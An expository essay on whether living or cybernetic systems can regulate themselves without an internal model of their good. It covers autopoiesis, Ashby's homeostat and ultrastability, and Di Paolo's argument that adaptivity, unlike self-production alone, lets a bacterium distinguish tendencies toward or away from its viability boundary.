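# Adaptivity and the viability boundary: whether a system can regulate itself without an internal model of what is good for it

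## The question and the concepts it needs

A household thermostat keeps a room near a temperature a person has chosen. It measures the air temperature, compares it with a stored target, called a set point, and switches the heating on or off accordingly. A bacterial cell also keeps many of its own conditions fairly steady, and if it runs out of energy, its chemistry stops and it falls apart. But nobody chose a set point for the cell, and it has no obvious component that stores one.

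Enactivists are philosophers and cognitive scientists who look for the roots of mind in the activity of living things. They hold that a cell can tell helpful conditions from harmful ones by regulating itself relative to the limits of its own survival, and that nothing inside it has to represent those conditions or a goal. Mainstream cognitive science explains intelligent behaviour by internal representations, so it is natural from that side to expect that a system which reliably does what is good for it contains some record of what that is. This raises the question of whether a system can regulate itself without an internal model of what is good for it.

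Part of the difficulty is that "internal model of what is good" can mean at least three things:

- A model of the surroundings, meaning structure inside the system that tracks or predicts how the environment behaves. A weather forecasting program has one, and it contains nothing about which weather is good.
- A stored target or value, such as the thermostat's set point. A thermostat has this without any model of the weather.
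- A mere measurement of the system's own state, as a fuel gauge gives for a car.

These are easy to separate in a thermostat but harder elsewhere. The safety valve on a pressure cooker opens when the steam pushes harder than a spring. An engineer chose the spring's stiffness to suit a maximum pressure, so in one sense the valve has a target, but no part of it compares two values. Someone who denies that cells have internal models could be denying any or all of the three, and each denial needs different evidence.

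### Autopoiesis and enactivism

The enactive account of life starts from autopoiesis (roughly, "self-production"). In *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, Maturana and Varela (1980) define an autopoietic system as a network of processes that produces components, which in turn sustain the network and mark it off as a unit in space. The computational biologist Randall Beer titled his introduction to an early paper on the subject *A Factory that Makes Itself*. Neither a car nor a crystal is autopoietic, because a car's parts are made by other processes, in a factory, and a crystal is defined by a fixed spatial arrangement, with no ongoing production.

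Di Paolo and Thompson (2012), in *The Enactive Approach*, show the loop in a cell. The membrane keeps catalysts from drifting away, so reactions inside can continue, and those reactions make the material that repairs the membrane. They add the condition of precariousness, which means that a process in the network stops or runs down if the rest of the network no longer supports it. The thermostat doesn't meet this condition, because it remains undamaged when the heating is unplugged and temperature regulation stops, whereas a cell disintegrates if its metabolism stops for long enough.

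Enactivism builds a theory of mind on this biology. Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch launched it in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Enactivism*, they defined cognition as the "bringing forth" of domains of significance through an organism's activity. That is, cognition is something a living system does in keeping itself going, and its world consists of what matters to that activity. They rejected the idea that minds work by collecting information about a ready-made world and computing over representations of it. Other varieties of enactivism put less weight on biology, but the claim about cells belongs to this one.

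### Why the founders rejected representations

The hostility to representation came partly from laboratory work. Around 1960 the Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana worked with Jerome Lettvin on the frog's eye, and they described cells in the retina as detectors of features in an outside world. In his introduction to the 1980 book, Maturana recounts how the same approach failed when he turned to colour vision. Many different mixtures of wavelengths, in many spatial arrangements, produce colour experiences that a person cannot tell apart, so he and his colleagues could not map the coloured world onto the activity of nerve cells. They tried correlating retinal activity with the subject's colour experience instead, and Maturana reports that this let them generate the observer's whole range of colours. He concluded that the nervous system is a closed network, that outside events trigger its activity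 without specifying what that activity will be, and that nothing in its operation separates perception from hallucination.

Maturana (1970) wrote in *Biology of Cognition* that a "living system is not a goal-directed system," and gave two illustrations. In the first, a pilot lands in complete darkness by keeping his instrument readings within certain limits. When his friends congratulate him, he is bewildered, since all he did was control some dials. In the second, two groups of thirteen workers each build a house. The first group has a leader with a full set of plans. The members of the second group each get an identical book of local instructions about what to do in given positions and relations, with no drawings and no mention of a house. Maturana thought that genes and nervous systems work like the second group's books, and that the house, as a goal, exists only in an observer's description.

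The two illustrations exclude different kinds of representation, but neither excludes every kind. The builders in the second group have no stored picture of the end state, but each has to register his own position to use the instructions. The pilot cannot see the ground, but he has readings and limits to hold them within, which makes him look rather like a thermostat. Maturana allows that the readings themselves may specify the plan as the flight goes on, which would weaken the resemblance. The landing also succeeds only because the altimeter varies with altitude. The colour experiments show that the retina does not simply copy wavelengths, which a defender of representation can accept. The defender can also accept that a hallucinating brain works just as a perceiving one does, because on most accounts whether a representation is correct depends on the world outside.

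Later enactivists kept Maturana's biology but relaxed his austere view of organisms. In *Living Systems*, Villalobos and Ward (2015) write that Maturana treats organisms like any other natural phenomenon, with no purposes and nothing good or bad for them, while Thompson and Ezequiel Di Paolo credit each organism with norms of its own. A norm is a standard by which a state or an action counts as better or worse. Villalobos and Ward argue that the circular organisation both camps accept does not by itself justify talk of norms. If Maturana is right, a cell may well lack a model of what is good for it, but only because nothing is good for it except in someone's description.

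### Representation and the possibility of error

In this dispute, a representation is an internal state that stands for something, can be wrong about it, and guides behaviour in place of that thing. The definition needs to be strict enough that whether a system has a representation makes a difference.

The middle condition matters most. Philosophers often regard the capacity for misrepresentation as essential to genuine representation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), and an example in that entry shows why. Joan sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. A theory of representation has to allow for her error, but a theory that says a mental state is about whatever causes it does not. On that theory, Joan's state is about cats or small foxes, so neither she nor anyone else could ever be mistaken.

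The philosopher Fred Dretske allowed for false representations by distinguishing representing from indicating. A state can indicate that sugar is present only if sugar is present, so false indication is impossible by definition. A state represents sugar if it has the *function* of indicating sugar, and it can fail at that function, as a damaged heart can fail to pump. Philosophers who take this view usually trace the functions of biological parts to natural selection.

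The distinction is fairly clear in a cell. The amount of stored energy cannot misrepresent itself, so if it directly speeds up or slows down a process, the process depends on the cell's state but nothing yet represents that state. A separate molecule that responds to low energy might also respond by mistake when the store is full, so it is at least a candidate for a representation. A thermostat's sensor is also a candidate, because a candle held under it can turn the heating off in a cold room. But the sensor's function comes from the people who designed the device, and a theory of how minds get their content cannot rest on functions that already depend on somebody's intentions.

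If Dretske's test is read loosely, nearly any sensor shaped by selection would pass it. Representations would then be everywhere in biology, and the enactivist would lose almost by definition. Requiring the state to guide behaviour in place of the thing it stands for makes the test somewhat stricter. How strict it should be is still disputed, and some of the disagreement about simple organisms is really about this.

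### The viability boundary

The enactive claim also needs a clear definition of "the limits of survival". The usual one goes back to the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who pictured an organism's physiological limits as a boundary around the states in which it is alive. Bich and Arnellos warn in *Autopoiesis Autonomy and Organizational Biology* that Ashby's framework and autopoiesis rest on different, often incompatible assumptions. Ashby's picture therefore probably captures only part of what Maturana and Varela meant, but it makes the enactive claim precise enough to test.

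McShaffrey and Beer (2026), in *Viability Space Decomposition*, give a modern version. Let $x$ stand for the state of the organism and its environment, as a list of numbers. Some of these numbers, such as temperature or stored energy, must stay within limits if the organism is to survive, and they are its essential variables. The viability region is the set of states that respect all the limits, and the viability boundary is its edge. The state changes according to

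$$\frac{dx}{dt} = F(x)$$

and death occurs when $x$ is on the boundary and $F(x)$ points outward. Formally, if $n(x)$ is an arrow pointing straight out of the region at $x$, the condition is $F(x) \cdot n(x) > 0$. This is what "outward velocity" means. Touching the boundary is not enough: an organism that reaches the edge and moves along it or back inward is still alive.

Take a cell with one essential variable, its stored energy $x$, which must be at least 2 units. It takes in $c$ units per hour and spends energy at a rate of half its store per hour, so that

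$$\frac{dx}{dt} = c - 0.5x$$

With an intake of 3, a store of 6 holds steady because spending is also 3. If food becomes scarce and intake drops to 0.5, the store shrinks and reaches 2 after about 3.2 hours. The rate of change is then 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the store leaves the region and the cell dies. If intake had returned to 3 just as the store reached 2, the rate would have been 3 − 1 = +2, and the cell would have recovered.

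McShaffrey and Beer insist on distinguishing dying from death. Dying is a process inside the viability region, which lasts 3.2 hours in this example, and death is the event that ends it. According to the equation, the starved cell would settle at a store of 1, where intake and use balance again. But the cell dies when its store falls to 2, and the equation, which describes a living cell, no longer applies.

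The limit of 2 is a fact about the cell, but it does not appear in the equation for how the store changes. Whether anything in the cell responds to the limit is a separate question. With an intake of 3, a cell knocked down from 6 units to 5 drifts back up because a smaller store needs less upkeep. This is robustness, which means enduring a disturbance without doing anything to counter it. Enactivists want more than robustness. Di Paolo, in *Autopoiesis, adaptivity, teleology, agency*, introduced the term adaptivity for the capacity to distinguish tendencies toward the boundary from tendencies away from it, and to counter those toward it.

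Suppose the cell takes in more food as its store falls, at a rate of $6 - 0.5x$, which can also be written as $3 + 0.5(6 - x)$. The first form reads like ordinary chemistry, in which a growing store slows uptake, while the second reads like a thermostat, with a normal intake of 3 plus a correction for any shortfall from a target of 6. The two are equal for every $x$, so an investigator could not tell from the cell's intake alone whether it has a set point. The investigator would have to examine the cell's parts to find out whether one of them holds the value 6 and whether changing that part alone shifts the level at which the cell settles.

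### Three questions for any case

Claims about regulation without a model therefore need checking one system at a time, and three questions do most of the checking:

1. What sets the limit? It might be the conditions of the system's own existence, or it might be a number that a designer or a modeller wrote down.
2. What signal does the regulation use? The candidates are the system's own state, a stored target with which it compares a measurement, and a proxy, meaning a signal that usually goes with what is good for the system without being it, as a smell goes with food.
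3. What, if anything, does the system represent? It could have states that stand for its surroundings, for what is good for it, for both, or for neither.

The three questions are easy to answer for the thermostat. The user sets the limit, and a freezing room does the device no harm. The signal is a reading of the air temperature compared with a set point. The reading can be wrong about the room, so it may count as representing the temperature. The set point records what the user wants, which is unrelated to what keeps the thermostat in existence. Only the first question is easy to answer for the cell, whose own chemistry sets the limit. The answers to the other two depend on the mechanism, and they may differ between a cell that steers by its energy store and one that steers by detecting sugar.

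## Ashby's homeostat

In the late 1940s the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a machine that could regain its balance after he had deliberately miswired it. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) used it to test a theory of how a brain could be mechanical and still learn behaviour that keeps an animal alive. For example, a kitten that meets its first fire may sniff at it or walk almost into it, but an experienced cat sits where its skin gets neither too hot nor too cold, and moves when the fire flares up or burns low. Di Paolo (2006) writes in *A framework for adaptive behaviour* that Ashby viewed the organism as a purposeless machine, so he had to explain purposeful behaviour rather than assume it.

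Ashby therefore called behaviour adaptive if it keeps the essential variables within physiological limits. He could not define it as the correct response to a stimulus, because "correct" would only mean whatever an experimenter thinks the animal ought to do. Blood glucose is one of his examples. Below about 0.06 per cent the tissues starve, and above about 0.18 per cent other harm occurs. When the level falls below about 0.07 per cent, the adrenal glands release adrenaline, which makes the liver turn its stores into glucose.

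### Four magnets and four switches

The homeostat has four units, each with a pivoted magnet that swings like a needle. The magnet's angle from the centre represents an essential variable. A wire on the magnet dips into a trough of water with a voltage across it, so the angle determines how much current the unit sends out. That current flows to coils in the other three units and pushes their magnets. Every connection has a direction and a strength. With some combinations of these settings, all four magnets return to the centre after a push, while with others each swing causes a larger one until the magnets are far to the side.

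Ashby could set the connections by hand or leave them to a stepping switch in each unit. The switch has 25 positions, and he filled them with values from a published table of random numbers. A relay sets the switch moving when the unit's magnet is about 45 degrees from the centre. The whole then works as follows:

1. Somebody pushes a magnet or changes a connection.
2. The magnets push on one another through the present connections. If these happen to be stable, the magnets settle at the centre and the switches stay where they are.
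3. If they are unstable, the deviation grows until a magnet passes 45 degrees. Its switch then steps to the next position, whose values have nothing to do with what went wrong.
4. The magnets move under the new connections for two or three seconds. If the magnet is still too far out, the switch steps again.
5. Once every magnet stays inside the limit, the switches stop, and the connections remain as they are until the next failure.

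Ashby called this arrangement ultrastability. It combines a fast loop of ordinary feedback among the magnets with a slow loop through the relays and switches, which changes how the fast loop works. In Ashby's 1960 definition, reproduced in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Ultrastable System*, the slow loop acts only when certain variables pass given limits. If the pause between trials is too short, the switch discards a good setting before the magnet has had time to come back, and if it is too long, a bad setting can do damage.

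### Recovery from reversed connections

In the simplest demonstration, Ashby connected one unit to itself and then reversed the connection, so the current that had pulled the magnet back now pushed it further out. The magnet passed the limit, and the first new switch position happened to be stable. When he reversed the connection again, three positions failed before the fourth brought the magnet back.

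A test with two units shows better why this is useful. A simplified version of the pair is

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = -x_1 + a x_2, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = -x_2 + b x_1$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the angles of the magnets, $a$ is the push of the second on the first, and $b$ is the push of the first on the second. The pair settles at the centre if $ab$ is less than 1 and runs away if it is more. With $a = 2$ and $b = -2$ the product is −4, and the pair is stable. Reversing $b$ by hand makes the product +4. If the switch then replaces $a = 2$ with $a = -2$, the product is −4 again and the pair has recovered. In Ashby's recording the switch did just this: before the reversal an upward push on the second magnet moved the first one up, and afterwards it moved it down.

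So neither connection is right or wrong by itself. Ashby thought this was the main difficulty in explaining learning. An engine driver who crosses to the other side of the cab has to open the throttle by bending his elbow, the movement that used to close it, so no single nerve cell could have the "correct" response built in. The slow loop avoids the difficulty because it tests whole combinations by their result.

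The homeostat also copes with changes its builder never planned for. After finishing the machine, Ashby tied two of the magnets together with a light glass fibre. The system became unstable, the switches stepped, and it settled again. When he removed the fibre, it became unstable again because the new connections were stable only with the fibre in place. *Mortal Computation* (2023) notes that the homeostat could adapt even to a cut wire, because the switch could bring in another circuit. Ashby compared the machine to an automatic pilot. If a mechanic connects the ailerons the wrong way round, an ordinary autopilot makes every roll worse until the aircraft is lost. An ultrastable one would do the same only until the roll passed its limit, and would then try other connections.

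### The cost of blind search

Ashby estimated that a builder would have to adjust at least a thousand quantities to stabilise an ordinary linear system of a thousand variables, but would need to specify only about six things if the system were ultrastable. The builder pays for this in search time. Suppose a share $p$ of all switch combinations is stable and each trial is an independent draw. The average number of trials $T$ satisfies

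$$T = 1 + (1-p)\,T$$

because there is always one trial, and with probability $1-p$ the search is back where it began. Hence $T = 1/p$. (The real machine departs from this a little, because its switches step through their positions in order and only the units in trouble move.)

Four switches with 25 positions each give $25^4 = 390{,}625$ combinations. If a tenth of them are stable, the search takes ten trials on average, or 20 to 30 seconds, although about one search in three takes longer. If only one combination is stable, the search takes 390,625 trials on average, or more than eleven days at two and a half seconds per trial.

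Search time grows much faster when one setting has to suit several situations. Ashby tried two situations by occasionally reversing one connection by hand, and the machine settled on a switch position that was stable in both. But suppose each setting has a one in ten chance of suiting any given environment, independently of the others. Its chance of suiting $N$ environments is then one in $10^N$. If the search takes one second for a single environment, it takes 100 seconds for three and 320 billion years for twenty. Ashby concluded that our brains do not use this method.

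Ashby's solution was to let the parts adapt separately. If each of twenty parts has a one in ten chance of success per trial and keeps its setting once it succeeds, the last part finishes after about 35 trials on average, or three and a half seconds at the same speed. This is faster because the parts no longer all have to succeed on the same trial.

In *Adaptation in Iterated and Serial Systems*, a chapter of the book's second edition, Ashby (1960) argues that the ordinary world allows this. Most things around an animal stay constant most of the time, and most changes affect little else. Dipping a pen in an inkwell, for example, disturbs hardly anything else in the room. The homeostat is untypical because every variable in it acts on every other. Ashby cites an experiment in which a sea anemone was fed filter paper soaked in meat juice on one side of its mouth and learned to refuse it after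 eight or ten trials. When the experimenter moved to the other side, the animal accepted the paper again until that side had also learned to refuse it.

Extra connections between the parts can slow adaptation. If one part's switches affect a second part, the second can't settle until the first has, which roughly doubles the time. If the first part's everyday activity affects the second, the second's conditions keep changing, and it may take almost indefinitely long to settle. Where the environment links tasks in a chain, an animal has to learn them in order, as a puppy must learn to run before it can catch rabbits. Ashby accepted that some environments are too closely interconnected for this kind of adaptation to work, and he expected living things to fail there too.

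The argument relies on the organism being divided in roughly the same places as its environment. Ashby answered that these divisions can be temporary, because variables that stay constant for long periods split a system into parts that are separate while those variables stay constant. This makes the solution plausible, but the original four-unit machine doesn't demonstrate it.

The machine also does not remember earlier adaptations. If it adapts to one environment and then to another, it has to start its search from scratch when the first returns. Ashby pointed this out himself, and added that a child does not forget two times two by learning two times three. Later designers have kept the two loops and changed what they act on. *Adapting to inverted vision* is the best-known test of neural controllers built on the idea, and *Associative Memory for Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) describes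 a computer memory whose slow loop rewires it when it fails and also merges redundant parts.

### Does the homeostat contain a model?

Nothing in the homeostat describes its surroundings. The connection values are random, and the relay detects only that a magnet has gone too far, not why or which setting would help. *Mortal Computation* still says the machine has "an internal model of control", and a theorem in Conant and Ashby's (1970) *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* might seem to require one.

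The strongest evidence that the homeostat has a model is its switch settings after a successful search. In the two-unit test, the sign of one connection came to depend on the sign of the other, so an engineer who knew the machine could infer one from the other. Ashby wrote, in inverted commas, that the settings "took notice of" the glass fibre. But the settings worked only while the fibre was there, so they never guided behaviour in its place. They fit the fibre roughly as a key fits a lock. If every such fit counts as a model, the homeostat has one, but so do keys and worn shoes.

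The relay is a better candidate for a representation. It can be wrong, since a short circuit could close it while the magnet was at the centre, and its closing guides what happens next. It resembles the thermostat's sensor in both respects. It registers the state of the machine itself, and only as inside or outside the limit. The 45-degree limit is a stored value, though not a target, since the relay responds the same way to every angle inside it.

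The relay also does not respond to the direction of movement. A magnet swinging outward at 44 degrees triggers no rewiring, while one swinging back at 46 degrees can still cause the switch to step. The slow loop therefore lacks adaptivity in Di Paolo's sense, which depends on that direction. If 45 degrees were a true viability boundary, the machine would no longer be viable by the time rewiring began.

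Ashby recognized that the limits that trigger a change must lie inside the limits that kill. For example, the body releases adrenaline when blood glucose falls to 0.07 per cent, before the damage that occurs at 0.06. An organism without such a trigger is defenceless. Ashby cited a seven-year-old girl who could not feel pain, and whose mother more than once smelled burning flesh and found her leaning against a hot stove. Even a well-placed trigger doesn't protect against sudden changes. If some position of the magnets released a powerful spring that dragged them off centre, the homeostat would do nothing to avoid that position. Ashby took such failures as support for his theory, because animals also walk into traps and swallow tasteless poison.

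### Whose limits are they?

Ashby chose the point at which the homeostat's relay closes. A magnet at 60 degrees does the machine no harm, and he could have set the relay to close at 30 degrees without endangering anything. *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition* (2026) takes a more favourable view of essential variables, describing them as intrinsic to the system and their limits as internal norms, which would bring Ashby close to some enactivists. The relay is inside the machine, and the rewiring needs no instruction from outside, but a thermostat's set point is also inside its case. A limit can be located inside a system without originating there, and in both devices a person chose the limit.

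The philosopher Hans Jonas, an important influence on enactivism, raised this objection against cybernetics in general. He distinguished serving a purpose from having one. A feedback device serves the purpose of whoever built or uses it. Feedback explains how the device reaches the goal, but doesn't make the goal the device's own. An organism, for Jonas, must keep exchanging matter with its surroundings to exist, so it has something at stake in what it does. According to *Naturalized Teleology* (2023), he also held that the reality of purposes in nature rests on lived experience and not on scientific explanation. The objection to the homeostat doesn't depend on that claim.

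One reply would be to build a homeostat that burns out if a magnet passes 60 degrees. The machine's survival would then depend on staying within this outer limit. This answers part of the objection, but the builder would still choose the relay's setting, and the machine, like the thermostat, would survive being switched off.

Stefano Franchi has argued that the homeostat should change our view of life, and that organisms too are passive and act only when something disturbs them. *For Biological Systems, Maintaining Essential Variables Within Viability Limits Is Not Passive*, a commentary on his article, replies that a living system has to work constantly to stay within its limits, and that Ashby was studying adaptivity rather than autonomy. This seems right about the machine, which can rest at the centre until something disturbs it, whereas a cell that rested in that way would soon run out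 of energy.

In *Life After Ashby*, Froese and Stewart (2010) extend the criticism to autopoiesis. They argue that Maturana and Varela's original theory is necessary but not sufficient for distinguishing the living from the non-living, and that among other things it fails to account for norms. Bich and Arnellos object that Froese and Stewart reach this conclusion by attributing Ashby's whole framework to the theory, with little evidence beyond a few shared terms and a couple of citations. They note that Maturana mentions ultrastability only in connection with the nervous system. They add that Ashby describes how fixed components change state, but not how a system produces those components. The homeostat can rewire itself, but it doesn't make its own magnets, coils or switches.

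## Di Paolo's argument from a bacterium in a sugar gradient

Many bacteria swim toward higher concentrations of sugar. Unlike Ashby's homeostat, they need a steady supply of energy to stay in existence, so it seems natural to say that more sugar is better for them. Enactivists mean this literally, and they think it can be true of a bacterium that contains no record of what is good for it. Ezequiel Di Paolo gave the main argument for this view in the 2005 paper that introduced adaptivity. He arrived at it by correcting an earlier argument by Andreas Weber and Francisco Varela.

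### Weber and Varela's argument from self-production

*Life after Kant* (Weber and Varela, 2002) starts from Kant's view that people have to judge an organism as if it had purposes, because they cannot understand it through mechanical causes alone. Kant left open whether organisms really have purposes. Many modern biologists treat purposes as a convenient way of talking about the results of natural selection, but Weber and Varela argue that autopoiesis makes them real. Varela came to this view late. He and Maturana had excluded purposes from the original theory, and according to *Life, sense-making, and subjectivity* (Bogotá, 2024), in 1999 he still preferred to talk about sense-making and avoid the "elusive principle of purpose."

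Their argument has four steps:

1. A cell produces itself, and so maintains an identity distinct from its surroundings.
2. Maintaining that identity is the cell's basic purpose, which gives it a norm.
3. The cell evaluates what it encounters by this norm.
4. Its surroundings therefore mean something to it, so self-production is enough for sense-making.

To support the claim about evaluation, Weber and Varela write that outside influences matter to a cell only because they affect its continued existence, and that each one therefore attracts or repels it. Their example, from Varela's earlier work, is sucrose, which becomes food only when a bacterium swims toward it and uses it to stay alive. They also deny that the genes store the goal, because they think a genetic programme has effects only as the living body interprets it according to present needs. If the argument worked, the bacterium would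 have values without any stored description of them.

### Why self-production is not enough

Di Paolo accepts that a self-producing system has something to lose, but denies that this is enough for it to evaluate anything. Autopoiesis is all or nothing, since at any moment a network either is producing itself or isn't. Someone falling off a cliff is as autopoietic halfway down as at the top, so by the norm of self-production alone, nothing has gone wrong until they hit the ground.

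The same problem arises for the cell in the earlier example, which dies if its stored energy $x$ falls below 2 units. If being alive is the only norm, the value of a state is

$$V(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x \ge 2 \\ 0 & \text{if } x < 2 \end{cases}$$

A cell with a store of 6 and a cell with a store of 2.1 both score 1 because both are alive. The score changes only when the cell dies, and then there is no cell left to evaluate anything. A bacterium is alive at both ends of an ordinary sugar gradient, so this norm cannot explain why it swims one way rather than the other.

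Weber and Varela might reply that a bacterium at the sugary end will probably live longer, so a norm of continued existence does favour going there. That gives an observer good reason to call the sugary end better, but they claim that the cell itself does the evaluating. For the cell to do so, something in it has to work differently depending on whether things are improving or getting worse, and the definition of autopoiesis doesn't guarantee this.

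In *Reply to Commentaries*, Thompson (2011) gives two examples of self-production without adaptivity: micelles, which are tiny spheres of soap-like molecules that catalyse the formation of more such molecules, and a mathematical model of a membrane that keeps rebuilding itself. Both show how a system could separate itself from its surroundings without regulating its interactions with them. Thompson accepts Di Paolo's correction, but adds that every autopoietic system known in nature is also adaptive.

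### What adaptivity requires

Di Paolo's full definition has more parts than the short version given earlier. A system is adaptive if it can, in some circumstances, regulate its states and its relation to the environment so that, when its state is close enough to the viability boundary:

1. it distinguishes tendencies toward the boundary from tendencies away from it, and acts accordingly; and
2. as a result, it weakens the tendencies toward the boundary or turns them around, so that later states do not reach the boundary with an outward velocity.

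The qualification about circumstances allows for failure. A bacterium that dies in bleach still counts as adaptive if it could cope with milder threats. The qualification about closeness allows a system to do nothing while it is safe. The regulation can change the system's inside, as when a cell starts to use a reserve nutrient, or its situation, as when it moves elsewhere. The system also has to save itself by distinguishing tendencies, so a starving bacterium is not adaptive merely because a current happens to carry it to food.

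A robust system may survive just as well without distinguishing anything. For example, a bacterium with a thick wall may live in water that would burst one with a thinner wall. Its viability region is larger, but it does nothing different as it nears the edge of that region. The earlier cell that drifts back from 5 units of energy to 6 is also only robust, because it follows the same upkeep rule whether its energy store is rising or falling.

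### Two cells with the same energy

Two hypothetical cells each have 4 units of energy and die if their store falls below 2. Both use energy at a rate of half their store per hour, currently 2 units per hour. One is in a rich patch and takes in 3 units per hour, so its store is rising at 1 unit per hour. The other is in a poor patch and takes in 0.5, so its store is falling at 1.5 units per hour. If nothing changes, the first cell's store will level off at 6 units, and the second cell will die in about 2.2 hours.

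The two cells are equally well off by the all-or-nothing norm, and a gauge that measured only the store would give the same reading in both. Suppose each cell begins to search for food whenever its store is below 3. The starving cell then does nothing for the first 0.8 hours, which leaves it 1.4 hours to find food. A recovering cell with a store of 2.5 in the rich patch is gaining 1.75 units per hour, but the rule sends it away from its food. A cell that searches whenever its store is falling does better in both situations, because it starts searching at once when it is starving and stays where it is while it recovers.

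Two outcomes would satisfy the second part of the definition. If the starving cell quickly finds a patch that supplies 1.5 units per hour, its store keeps falling, but more slowly, and levels off at 3. If it finds the rich patch, its store starts to rise. The store does not cross 2 in either case.

Read strictly, the definition excludes the cell that searches below 3, because that cell responds to the level of its store and not to the direction in which the level is changing. Ashby's relay fell short for the same reason. This may seem harsh, since responding to a low level can keep an organism alive. A looser reading would count any regulation that reliably turns falls into rises, but it would also admit ordinary thermostatic control, which does not distinguish improvement from deterioration. Di Paolo's case for sense-making needs that distinction, so he probably has to accept the strict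 reading and exclude such cells.

### Degrees of better and worse

Once a system responds to tendencies, its norms can come in degrees. Bacteria swim away from phenol, a poison, and a weak dose can be bad for a bacterium without being about to kill it. Bogotá's restatement of the argument centers on the claim that an organism has to distinguish degrees of good and bad, not merely life from death, to remain viable over time.

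It is less clear how to measure the degrees. Hours until death is a natural measure for the starving cell, but it doesn't distinguish a cell that levels off at 3 from one that levels off at 6, since both would live indefinitely if nothing changed. The all-or-nothing problem then returns. The cell at 6 is better off only because conditions may get worse, so a full ranking depends on which disturbances the organism is likely to meet, as well as on the organism itself. If the organism has several essential variables, the definition also doesn't specify how to weigh them against each other. For example, a bacterium that swims into warmer, more sugary water may be moving away from its energy limit and toward its temperature limit.

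Organisms have to deal with such conflicts, and Di Paolo describes adaptivity as many-layered because one regulatory process can respond to another. A hummingbird's response to low energy, for example, can change its response to cold. It burns energy to stay warm, but if its reserves run low at night, it may let its body temperature fall.

The idea also gives Di Paolo an account of illness. By the norm of self-production, a sick organism is doing as well as a healthy one until it dies. Drawing on the French physician and philosopher Georges Canguilhem, Di Paolo treats illness as a failure of regulation in an organism that is still alive. In untreated diabetes, for instance, blood glucose stays too high because the body makes too little insulin or responds to it poorly. Such a failure can go unnoticed at first. If a cell that can no longer search for food sits at 6 units beside a healthy one,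 the difference appears only when food becomes scarce.

Finally, agency is the regulation of a system's exchanges with the world, which enactivists call its coupling. A bacterium short of its usual sugar might make enzymes that digest a different one, which changes only its own chemistry. If it swims elsewhere, it changes what it will be exposed to, and Di Paolo counts this as agency. The bacterium and the water push on each other, but as Bogotá explains, only the organism modulates the interaction, and it does so in a way that serves its own continuation. So a bacterium that swims out of a cloud of phenol is acting, but one carried along by a current is not. Agency in this sense doesn't require beliefs, plans or experience.

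### Where the argument claims to avoid representation

Di Paolo argues that a system has to recognise tendencies in its present states alone. He is responding to the problem that a tendency concerns the future, so a system that distinguishes tendencies seems to need to represent what will happen. The starving cell's present condition only has to differ from that of the cell that is gaining energy, and the difference has to affect what the starving cell does next. The cell need not compare its energy store with a representation of its own death.

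There are at least two ways a cell could manage this. Some process in it might respond to intake and spending together, and speed up when spending is the larger. Both flows are going on now, and neither is a record of anything. Or a second substance, $y$, might follow the store with a delay:

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = 3(x - y)$$

If the store falls steadily by 1.5 units per hour, $y$ ends up 0.5 units above it. If the store rises, $y$ ends up below it, so the sign of $x - y$ gives the direction of change. The mechanism uses only present quantities, but $y$ depends on what the store was a short time ago, and a critic could fairly call it a memory. The mechanism can also fail when the store changes slowly, because a fall of 0.03 units per hour produces a gap of only 0.01, which random fluctuations could easily hide. *E. coli* compares present conditions with recent ones in a broadly similar way, and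 whether it represents anything in doing so depends on the details of its chemistry.

Every physical mechanism works from its present state, including a weather program whose forecast for tomorrow is a pattern in the computer's memory today. The restriction to present states therefore can't by itself exclude representation. Di Paolo does establish the weaker claim that a system can meet his definition without representing the future.

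The cell does not need to record its limit of 2 either, as long as it searches whenever its store is falling. This works partly because the example has only a lower limit. Blood glucose also has an upper limit, so a fall from 0.17 per cent is a move towards safety, while a fall from 0.07 per cent is dangerous. A system with two limits has to respond to the level as well as its direction. It could do this with a stored target between them, but there are other ways. The pancreas releases insulin when glucose is high and glucagon when it is low, and the balance between these hormones can hold glucose steady even if no single part stores the value at which it settles.

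The philosopher Albert Newen objected to Thompson that cognition needs internal representations of goal states, and that without them there are only mechanisms, not norms. Thompson replies that a norm is a relation between the system and its environment, not something inside the system. The energy example partly supports him. How dangerous an energy store of 4 is depends on the cell's upkeep and the food around it, and no part of the cell has to describe that relation. But the relation cannot by itself turn the flagellum, the rotating filament that drives a swimming bacterium. Some component has to respond to the cell's situation, and Thompson's reply leaves open whether that component represents anything.

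### What self-production contributes

Thompson argues that adaptivity is "not an external add-on" to autopoiesis but a more complex form of it, because the process a living cell regulates is its own self-production. Adaptivity alone would therefore not satisfy an enactivist. An engineer could give Ashby's homeostat a relay that responds to the direction a magnet is moving, but Ashby would still have chosen the limit, whereas a cell's limit comes from what its self-production can withstand.

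But the dependence runs only one way. If micelles produce themselves without being adaptive, adaptivity does not follow from self-production, and enactivists have to add it as a separate condition. Thompson does this openly by defining life as autopoiesis plus adaptivity. This makes it true more or less by definition that every living thing makes sense of its world. The empirical part of the claim is that all natural cells are adaptive.

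Di Paolo's version also keeps Weber and Varela's assumption that self-maintenance gives a cell a norm of its own. Barrett questions this assumption, asking whether precariousness gives an organism grounds to value itself. A cell that would fall apart without its own activity depends on that activity, but it doesn't follow that continuing is good for the cell. Adaptivity doesn't show that it is, because it only explains how a cell could respond to a norm it already has.

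Some of the vocabulary also suggests more than the definition provides. In a separate essay, Thompson (2011) describes adaptivity as being able to "monitor and regulate" self-production in relation to conditions "registered as improving or deteriorating." Such language can suggest that a starving cell anticipates its death. Registering a condition could just mean being affected by it, as a barometer is affected by the weather. It could also mean that the cell classifies its condition and can get it wrong, which comes close to representation in the strict sense. We can't tell which meaning is right without knowing the mechanism.

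A bacterium that swims up a sugar gradient might be responding to its own energy or to the sugar outside, which is a proxy for energy. Di Paolo's definition seems to allow both, if the response distinguishes the right tendencies. But if the bacterium detects only sugar, it is doubtful that it monitors its own viability at all. It might just be built to follow sugar, and natural selection would explain why following sugar usually keeps it alive.

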